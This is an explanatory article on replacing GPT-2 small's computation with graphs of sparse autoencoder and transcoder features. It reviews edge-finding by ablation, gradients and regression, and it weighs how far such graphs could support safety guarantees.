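# Substitute computation graphs built from sparse autoencoder features, and whether they could support safety guarantees

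## What it means to replace a model's computation graph

A substitute computation graph is a second description of a trained neural network. It replaces the network's own parts, its neurons and attention heads, with units learned from the network's activity in another round of training. The graph's edges represent how earlier units compute later ones, from input to output. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research aimed at reverse-engineering trained networks into parts a person can follow. Researchers have tried it mostly on language models, very often on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards.

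### GPT-2 small as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and about 124 million parameters, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). It is a transformer with 12 blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each attention layer has 12 heads that run in parallel, for a total of 144, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons.

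The residual stream connects these parts. At each token position the model holds a vector of 768 numbers, which starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) likens the stream to a working memory. Each head and each MLP layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added, so a result from layer 2 is still one of the terms when layer 9 takes its input. Multiplying the output weights of one part by the input weights of another gives the strength of the direct link between them, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight.

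An attention head moves information from one token position to another. One half of the head compares the vectors at pairs of positions and produces attention weights, which say how much each position draws on the positions before it. The other half is a fixed linear map that determines what the head carries across. With the attention weights held constant, a head's output is a linear function of the stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of those through a curved function, and brings the result back down to 768. That curve makes it hard to say which part of the input caused which part of the output. At the top of the stack a last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into 50,257 scores, the logits, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. (A normalisation step also rescales the vector before each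 part takes it in.)

A model's calculation is already a computation graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines one as a set of nodes, which are terms in the calculation, and edges, which are the interactions between them. We can choose how finely to divide the calculation into nodes. With one node for each attention head, each MLP layer, the starting vector and the output, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes. Each node feeds every later node, except that heads in the same layer do not feed each other, which gives 11,611 edges.

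Wang and colleagues used this kind of graph to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about two people. For example, Mary and John visit a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads mark the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name. A subgraph responsible for one behaviour, like this one, is called a circuit.

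### Why heads and neurons make poor nodes

The labels in that circuit hold for one kind of sentence. On long repeated strings of random tokens, Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers and related heads also affect the prediction of the next token, so they do more than move names. When the researchers knocked out the three main name movers, other heads took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, later inspected ten salient features for each of the 144 heads and warned that a head with several roles can look as if it had only one.

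Neurons are no better as nodes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. An edge that ends at this neuron is well defined as arithmetic, but a reader learns very little from it, because the neuron's activity could mean any of four unrelated things.

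The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Directions that aren't perpendicular interfere, so reading one property picks up a little of the others. But rare properties seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of interference. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have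 room for far more properties.

Whether the properties can be recovered depends on the readout method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, two properties in one dimension. If one is stored as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each property unexplained. A readout that can set negative values to zero recovers nearly everything once the properties are rare enough.

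Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for just one situation, the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to about 0.7, so ordinary training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### Learned features as nodes

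A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of active units. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, who built feature graphs for GPT-2 small, give it this form:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f

loss = ||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁

Here x is a vector from the model, for example the 768 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The encoder multiplies x by the matrix W_E, adds the bias b_E, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The result, f, has one number per feature, called its activation, and is normally much longer than x. The decoder then reconstructs x from f. Each column of W_D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each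 scaled by its feature's activation. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, so a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Some SAEs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest values.

A feature here is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and corresponds to a direction in the activations. An SAE's full set of features is its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used a model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples and closely studied one with 4,096 features. By their criteria, a dictionary is good if people can describe when each feature is active, each feature's effects on later computation fit that description, and the features account for much of what the layer does.

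None of these is in the loss, which rewards only reconstructing x from a few active features. People label the features afterwards by looking at the text on which each one fires. High evaluation scores can be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

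Ge and colleagues trained an SAE on the word embedding and on the output of every attention layer and MLP layer, which covers everything that adds to the residual stream except the position vector. Any vector in the stream then exactly equals the sum of the active features' directions, the position vector and a set of error terms, where each error is the part x − x̂ that an SAE failed to rebuild. This rewrites the contents of the stream in terms of features, but the original network still computes them. The proxy model in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) also keeps the original network, since it only feeds x̂ in place of x into the remaining layers. In both cases the SAEs provide nodes for a substitute graph, but the edges between them have to come from another source.

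### What the graph asserts

A substitute graph is fixed once one has said what its nodes are, what its edges assert and what it must reproduce.

The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the output logits, and the features, each at a given layer and token position. The graph also has error nodes, which hold the part of the model's activations that the features fail to reconstruct. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no interpretation, so Ge and colleagues call them "uninterpretable leaf nodes".

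An edge from v to u asserts a direct effect: with everything else held still, the activity of v contributes this much to the activity of u. In the graphs of Ge and colleagues the activation of u is

a_u = ReLU(Σ k_vu a_v)

with the sum running over all nodes v that feed u, and k_vu the weight of the edge. That is a much stronger statement than a correlation. It says that the listed predecessors, with the listed weights, are sufficient to compute u. Other constructions define the weight differently, but each owes its reader some such statement, because otherwise there is nothing for an experiment to contradict.

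At a minimum, running the substitute graph forward should give nearly the same logits as the original model. To make this requirement precise, we have to specify how to measure the difference in logits and which inputs the requirement covers.

That set of inputs can be as small as one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs for single prompts, using a replacement model in which learned features stand in for the MLP layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two versions of this replacement model. The full version uses the features' approximation everywhere, while the local version adds back the reconstruction error so that the MLP outputs stay exactly as they were. The local version therefore matches the original model on that prompt by construction, which is not evidence that it would match on another. Even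 a small change of wording can alter the circuit. GPT-2 small answers "Mary" whether the sentence starts with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", but Ge and colleagues found subtle differences between the two circuits. A whole-model graph, which covers all inputs, would have to contain both circuits and the conditions under which each operates.

A replacement graph can also match a model's outputs without matching its mechanism. For example, a graph that always picks the first name in the sentence agrees with GPT-2 small on every prompt of the "Mary and John" form, but fails when the order is "John and Mary". More test sentences would catch that error, but they cannot catch every kind. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network with known workings that computes logical functions in several steps. The learned replacement could turn a chain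 of steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behaviour. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement reaches its predictions by the same intermediate steps as the original model. It has to be measured separately from output match, for instance by changing a feature in both models and comparing the effects.

### The Sparsify agenda

In April 2024, Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research and an early developer of SAEs, published a research agenda called Sparsify, which aims to replace an entire network in this way. He divides interpretability into three steps. The first, mathematical description, breaks the network into parts without saying what they mean. Semantic description then gives the parts meanings, and validation checks whether those meanings predict what the network does, for example when someone switches a part off. *Open Problems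 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) keeps these steps but calls them decomposition, description and validation.

Sharkey judges a set of parts by how well it trades off the accuracy of a description against its length. A printout of all the weights describes a network perfectly but is too long to be useful to a reader. Neurons each take too many words to describe because they are polysemantic. SAEs looked promising to him because their loss has a reconstruction term, which rewards accuracy, and a sparsity term, which limits how many parts are active on any one input. He conceded that he had no formal reason to expect sparse features to have meanings that can be stated briefly, only that it seemed to work. How short a full description could be is disputed.

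The central idea is what Sharkey calls a decompiled network, by analogy with recovering source code from a compiled program. Researchers would train SAEs at every layer, then train further sparse networks to predict each layer's features from those of the previous layer. The resulting network would compute with features from start to finish, without converting them back to neurons. He guessed that a community of researchers might achieve this in about a year and a half, but called the estimate highly uncertain. He has since also worked on splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations, which is the subject of his interview in the AXRP podcast episode *41* (2025).

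He had several safety uses in mind for the graph. Developers of large models would produce a decompiled version alongside each original, so that outside evaluators could run standard tests on it and regulators could demand particular internal properties. Evaluators could start from a worrying feature and work backwards to the inputs that trigger it. They might notice that a model has all the components of a dangerous skill before anyone has elicited it. Developers might also allow only a short list of capabilities, with "better guarantees" about behaviour on specific kinds of input.

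### Why a guarantee and not more tests

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. GPT-2 small accepts about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, so any test set covers a tiny fraction of them, and even a very long search can miss a failure that appears only under a rare phrase. A graph with fixed edges allows an argument that covers all inputs at once. Suppose the graph showed that only three features can raise the logit of some forbidden token, and suppose we could prove a cap on how active each feature ever gets. Multiplying each cap by its edge weight and adding the results would give a ceiling on that logit for every prompt. Defining a guarantee takes more care than this sketch, and the ceiling applies only to the graph. To extend it to GPT-2 small, we would also need a cap on how far the graph and the model can disagree on any input, which close agreement on a sample of text does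 not provide.

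## Edges between autoencoder features measured by ablation and gradients

One way to find edges between SAE features is to change one feature, let GPT-2 small compute the rest as usual, and record which later features change. The edges are then measurements of the original network, because none of its layers have been replaced.

### Removing one feature at a time

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a LessWrong post by David Udell, does this for one prompt at a time. Udell placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Because the stream carries everything computed so far, a feature can affect features two layers later only through the layer in between, so Udell only needed to measure effects from each layer to the next.

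He first ran the model normally and noted every feature's activation. Then he ran it again with one feature removed. If x is the residual stream vector, f_i the activation of feature i and d_i its direction, the edited vector is

x′ = x − f_i d_i

x′ retains whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the edit changes only feature i. The next layer computes on x′, the next SAE encodes the result, and the change in each feature j there becomes the weight of the edge from i to j. A negative weight means that j's activation fell when i was removed, so i had been increasing it. After repeating this for every feature, Udell selected the edges with the largest weights, then kept only those that joined into longer paths.

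Udell's main example is the prompt "Copyright (C", after which GPT-2 small gives a closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3%. The procedure returned four separate chains of features. In his interpretation, one tracks being inside a parenthesis, two concern words that begin with C, and one concerns acronyms. Features within a chain keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer. None of the chains reaches back to the token embeddings, and he suspects that attention layers write their features into the residual stream.

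To check these readings, Udell removed each chain on a different prompt where it ought to matter. After "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with", the closing parenthesis had a probability of 42.2%. Removing the parenthesis chain eliminated this probability, while removing the same number of arbitrary features at the same layers, as a control, lowered it by only 3.0 points. Removing the acronym chain lowered the probability of the right completion of "Foreign Direct Investment (F" by 80.7 points, from 99.9%, compared with 1.5 points for the control. The evidence for the two C-word chains is weaker. The most likely completion on their test prompt, "NET" at 14.9%, vanished when Udell removed either chain, but also when he removed the arbitrary features. For one chain, removal lowered the probability of another completion, "iti", by 10.4 points, compared with 1.9 for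 the control. For the other chain, the control had about the same effect.

Udell also tried the reverse, removing every feature except those in the graph. This is the closest one can come to running such a graph by itself. He reported that it "just makes a hash of the output logits" and concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, in which the graph is the circuit, must be false. The graph lists strong influences on one prompt, but it cannot replace the layers that produced them.

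### Gradients in place of ablations

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every feature, and dictionaries for GPT-2 small can hold tens of thousands of features per layer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used derivatives to estimate the effects of many features at once. In a sequel to the first post, David Udell and collaborators applied this algorithm to GPT-2 small, hoping to fully explain how the model reaches one prediction.

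Let L be the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The score of a feature j is

n_j = f_j · ∂L/∂f_j

The derivative says how fast the loss changes as the feature's activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the feature, compared with its absence, adds to the loss. Helpful features have negative scores. The edge from i to j is

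e_ij = f_i · ∂n_j/∂f_i

With ∂L/∂f_j held constant, the gradient edge equals f_i · ∂f_j/∂f_i · ∂L/∂f_j, which is the effect of feature i on feature j multiplied by the effect of j on the loss. An ablation edge in the earlier post measures only the effect of i on j, whereas a gradient edge is also zero if j does not affect the prediction.

The sequel uses SAEs on attention and MLP outputs as well as on the residual stream, so it could count the same effect twice. Feature A can affect C directly or through B, so the algorithm subtracts the effect along A→B→C before assigning a weight to A→C.

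On "Copyright (C", the gradient version recovered one of the C-word chains from the first post, and Udell judged that the method had passed this test. But the explanations disappointed him. For five prompts, he looked at the highest-scoring feature before the output and the tokens it promoted. Only two matched the model's top prediction: a closing-parenthesis feature for "Copyright (C", and a "question" feature for "To be or not to be, that is the". After "Make America Great", where the model gives "Again" a 95% probability, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words. After "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the top feature promoted computer code.

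Even in the two good cases, the upstream features did not help explain the downstream one. The three strongest inputs to the closing-parenthesis feature were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the same unclear features were also among the three strongest inputs to the "question" feature. Udell objected that the graph did not show why the model wrote what it did into the residual stream. He concluded that approximations made separately at each layer do not combine into a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers were probably necessary. Five prompts are weak evidence for so general a conclusion, but they do show that a feature can be interpretable even when its edges are not.

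### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues had set a different goal. They wanted the features responsible for a behaviour across a whole set of examples, and they defined responsibility by comparing pairs of inputs. Take "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when the model reads the first input but a takes the value it would have had on the second:

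IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the value by hand. Computing this exactly takes one run per node, so Marks and colleagues replace it with a straight-line approximation, known as attribution patching:

IE ≈ ∇_a m · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this estimate for every node. When there is no second input, a_patch is zero, and the formula becomes Udell's feature score with the sign reversed. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes, but its estimates were too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The experiments therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. This takes more computation but was much more accurate for those early nodes.

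Like Ge and colleagues, they include error nodes, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Each error node has an indirect effect, as other nodes do, which shows how much of a behaviour runs through parts that nobody has interpreted. They form a circuit by discarding the nodes and edges whose average effects fall below two chosen thresholds.

In their main experiments, Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and trained SAEs on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, they also used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, with publicly available SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* objects to requiring three SAEs per layer because they usually have more parameters than the model they describe.

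The test behaviour was agreement between subject and verb, in four kinds of sentence. To measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues fixed every node outside the circuit C at its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to pass one half, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500. These scores leave out the first two layers, whose features tend to respond to specific words that may not recur in new sentences. They also include the error nodes, and taking away the errors of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

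Completeness is the same fraction computed for everything outside the circuit, and should be close to 0. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds of them.

Marks and colleagues raised the node threshold to 0.1 to get a graph small enough to label by hand. This left 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the number information there. This is a sensible account of how the model might do the task, but the graph's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that it explained about a fifth of the model's performance.

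An incomplete graph can still be useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender, and removed those 55. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

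### Where measured edges mislead

A gradient is the slope of a curve at one point. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs ReLU(u − 1), where u is the activation of an earlier feature. At u = 2 the slope is 1, so the gradient estimate of the feature's effect is 2, although removing the feature would only lower the neuron's output from 1 to 0. At u = 0.5 the slope is 0, so the edge disappears, even though a stronger activation would make the neuron's output positive. Integrated gradients with ten points would give 0.8 in the first case, much closer to the true effect of 1, but the result still applies only to that one activation.

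An edge across an MLP layer of GPT-2 small passes through 3,072 neurons with nonlinear activations, so its weight on one prompt may be wrong on the next. In a footnote to *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, Udell reports scaling one layer-3 feature by a range of factors and finding that a layer-4 feature responded almost linearly, with a single jump. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of features on one prompt. An upper bound on a dangerous token's logit requires edge weights that hold on every input, which is one reason researchers turned to transcoders.

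Thresholds can also remove many small edges whose combined effect is large. A cut-off of 0.1 removes a thousand edges with a weight of 0.01 each, even though they add up to 10. The 86-node circuit suggests that this happens in practice, since most of the performance depended on nodes that the threshold had excluded. Bounding a model's output from such a graph requires either bounding the discarded edges as well or training the features so that few edges matter.

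Ablations and gradients can both miss causes, because they usually change one node at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so testing one rock at a time suggests that neither caused the break. Similarly, two features in a network might each be enough to push a third onto the flat part of its response curve. Removing either one would change almost nothing, so neither would get an edge to the third.

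A backup can also stay idle until the main cause is removed. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup attention heads took over when Wang and colleagues ablated the main name mover heads. A researcher can find such backups by removing the known cause and testing again. When two redundant causes act at the same time, there may be no known cause to start from, and testing every combination of features is infeasible. Mueller recommends using more varied data, searching over groups of components, and injecting features where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present. He grants that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that effects usually add up, so that each cause has a measurable effect. Missing some causes is therefore tolerable when explaining typical behaviour, but a safety guarantee fails if it misses even one route to a forbidden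 output.

Two strong edges in a row do not prove that the first feature affects the last. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Keeping only nodes that affect the final output does not solve this, because it can remove the earlier features that cause an important one. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but it had no incoming edges. Mueller reran the algorithm with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences in any order, to detectors of increasing sequences.

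### Whether the same features recur

A graph for a behaviour is most useful if the model relies on roughly the same nodes in each example, and if those nodes are not simply the ones it needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested for both properties on six tasks, including two-digit addition, the "Mary and John" task and science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the nodes with a gradient method and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the nodes kept in at least half of the examples.

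Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit with the loss when they remove another task's. Most of the study concerns attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons in five models, but Li and Subramani repeated it with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B:

| Nodes in Gemma-2-2B | Consistency | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
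|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Individual MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The last column is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy. The same heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but they are also much the same for every task. Features are about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, though feature circuits average 226 nodes and neuron circuits 2,242. Addition was the exception, with a consistency of 41%. A dictionary four times larger did not raise consistency on the three tasks where it was tested.

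In the "Mary and John" task, removing the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top features cut the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name many thousands of times less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features encode the sentence template, and that the features that determine the name vary between examples. If so, averaging over examples discards the features that matter most for choosing the name.

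The scoring method also affects which nodes are included in a circuit. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with a second gradient-based method on circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared an average of 23% of their combined nodes, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, shared 56%.

### Edges from regression

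Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many inputs and then predicts each later feature as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

Â = argmin_A ||Z_j − AᵀZ_i||² + λ||A||₁

Z_i and Z_j hold the feature activations at an earlier and a later layer, with one column per input, and A holds the edge weights. The penalty λ||A||₁ sets most of the weights to zero. The model's layers run in a fixed order, so the direction of every edge is known in advance.

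Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso, which uses regression, on 16 small synthetic transformers with known circuits and on the "Mary and John" task, using ordinary model components as nodes. It got an average of 3.16 edges wrong per case and took 16.3 seconds. Attribution patching with integrated gradients got 2.98 wrong and took 49.1 seconds, so by this measure CircuitLasso is about as accurate and three times as fast.

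Neither result is good in absolute terms. The synthetic circuits have 3.3 true edges on average, of which CircuitLasso missed 1.9 and integrated gradients missed 1.65. Both methods therefore missed at least half of the true edges, in networks far simpler than GPT-2 small. False edges were rarer, at about one for every two cases.

Yin and colleagues ran the regression on GPT-2 small itself, whose true graph is unknown, using 8,551 sentences and 32,768 SAE features per layer. They could trace a feature for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12, with the layer-11 version narrowing to "himself". But the layer-12 feature also received an edge from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst. They call this edge spurious and attribute it to sentences in which the two ideas occur together. Their procedure averages each feature over all the words of a sentence, so it easily picks up such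 co-occurrences.

Unlike a gradient, a regression weight is the same for every input, but only because the method fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects and use them to rank edges. This ranking takes little compute and can be used to choose which edges to test by ablation.

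## Transcoders and linear edges

A gradient edge across one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers is valid only for the prompt it was computed on, because the layer's slope changes with the rest of its input at that position. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames do the same, or whether on some prompts the Polish feature fires and the later one stays off. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general result, but it doesn't measure how much the edge matters on any particular prompt.

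### Replacing the layer

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore replace the MLP layer with a network whose edges are easier to read. A transcoder takes the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output from a small number of active features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ||MLP(x) − TC(x)||² + λ||z||₁

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target. The first term of an SAE's loss is ||x − SAE(x)||², so an SAE describes one set of activations. A transcoder is trained to output what the MLP layer would have computed, so it can run in the layer's place.

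A transcoder feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how active the feature is on a given input. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream when active. For GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 features per transcoder, eight times the number of neurons in the layer.

A transcoder makes the graph more linear even though it is itself an MLP with a nonlinear function in the middle. Ge and colleagues explain that this nonlinearity acts on features, which are nodes of the graph. In the original layer, the nonlinearity acts on neurons, and an SAE feature at the output mixes a great many of them. The neurons also have fixed virtual weights between them, but most neurons are polysemantic, and a large share are active on every token. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a transcoder makes the MLP's hidden units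 sparse but leaves its inputs and outputs dense.

### Deriving the edge

Let e_j be the encoder vector of feature j in a later layer and b_j its bias. The feature's activation is

a_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j)

where x is the residual stream vector that the later layer reads. Because the stream is a running sum, x includes the output of the earlier transcoder, which is the sum of its decoder vectors d_i, each scaled by its activation a_i. Multiplying out gives

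e_j · x = Σ a_i (d_i · e_j) + contributions from embeddings, attention heads and other layers

Feature i therefore contributes a_i (d_i · e_j). The activation a_i depends on the prompt, but the dot product d_i · e_j depends only on the trained weights, so we can compute it without running the model. This dot product is a virtual weight in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, here connecting two features.

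For example, if the earlier feature's decoder vector is (1, 0, 2) and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.5, 1, 0.25), the weight between them is the dot product, 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. This weight is the same on every prompt, so the earlier feature contributes 3 to the later one when its activation is 3, and 0.5 when its activation is 0.5.

This contribution is an input to the later feature's ReLU, which may still output zero. If the later feature has a bias of −4 and receives no other input, the total is −1 and the feature stays off. Shi and colleagues stress that the formula assumes the later feature is already active, so it does not show that one feature makes another fire. They also note that the fixed weight belongs to the transcoders. It describes GPT-2 small only to the extent that the transcoders approximate the MLP layers, and the derivation does not bound the effect of that approximation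 error on the edges. Such a bound would be needed to guarantee an upper limit on a forbidden token's logit.

Normalisation and attention complicate the formula. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer, by a factor that varies with the input, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant that they estimate from the activations. A feature can also reach a later token position through an attention head. If the head gives the earlier position an attention weight A, and W_OV is the fixed linear map it applies to what it carries, the contribution is

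a_i · A · (e_j · W_OV d_i)

They take A as given, which leaves open why the head attends where it does.

### Reading features from weights

Fixed weights make it possible to list which tokens directly activate a feature. The dot product of the feature's encoder vector with each of the 50,257 token embeddings gives a score for each token, and Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of scores a de-embedding. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Polish surnames.

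They then tried to work out what several features in a later layer respond to without seeing any of the text that activates them. In one case they traced a feature back to a semicolon at the current position, preceded by an opening parenthesis, a surname and a year. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this. Another attempt failed altogether. In a third they expected the feature to respond to past-tense synonyms of "catch", but its top examples were all "caught".

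The "caught" feature also shows what the approximation can lose. In the original model, its activation is 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball", so it responds to the participle. Replacing all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders changed these activations to 16.45 and 9.00. The edges of the transcoder graph add up to the new values, so a reader who trusted them would miss most of the grammatical distinction. The citation feature kept its meaning, but its activation on one prompt fell from 12.48 to 4.86.

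### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of features active per token, and fidelity by how much the language model's loss rises when the transcoder or SAE supplies the MLP output. At equal sparsity, transcoders were at least as faithful as SAEs in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for SAEs, and they concede that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

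To compare interpretability, one author rated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE in Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. The transcoder and SAE had similar L0 (44.04 and 47.85) and loss (3.35 and 3.36). The rater found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to favor either with samples of this size. There was a larger difference in how many of these interpretable features fired on a particular token regardless of context: 16 of the 38 SAE features, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

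Two later comparisons found transcoders less faithful than SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter version, and these raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did at the same L0. Its possible explanations include the different design of Gemma's MLP layers and training improvements that help SAEs more than transcoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two in Pythia-160M by having a language model describe each feature, then testing how well the description predicted which text activates it. With 32 active features per token, these predictions were right 78.7% of the time for transcoders and 70.2% for SAEs, but the transcoders raised the loss by 1.23% and the SAEs by 1.10%.

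Adding a linear term W_skip x to the transcoder's output removed this disadvantage. The resulting skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.73% in the same model, and its features were slightly easier to describe. In Gemma 2 2B it raised the loss by 0.53%, against 1.60% for an SAE. The edges remain fixed because the extra term is a fixed matrix, but part of the layer's computation now passes through that matrix instead of labeled features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In an image-generating model, *DifFRACT* (2026) found transcoders comparable to SAEs or modestly better in all six settings tested.

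The fidelity ranking changes with the model and the training recipe, so the evidence does not support a general one. It does suggest that fixed edges reduce fidelity only slightly.

### A linear graph of GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues had used SAEs to decompose GPT-2 small's residual stream into features. For the edges through the MLP layers, they used transcoders, training one with 24,576 features for each of the 12 layers, and they kept SAEs for the attention outputs. Once the attention weights on a prompt are fixed, every edge in the graph is linear, so doubling the earlier activation doubles its contribution, and no derivative is needed to approximate it. Effects over several steps can still be nonlinear, because the ReLU in each node can switch that node on or off.

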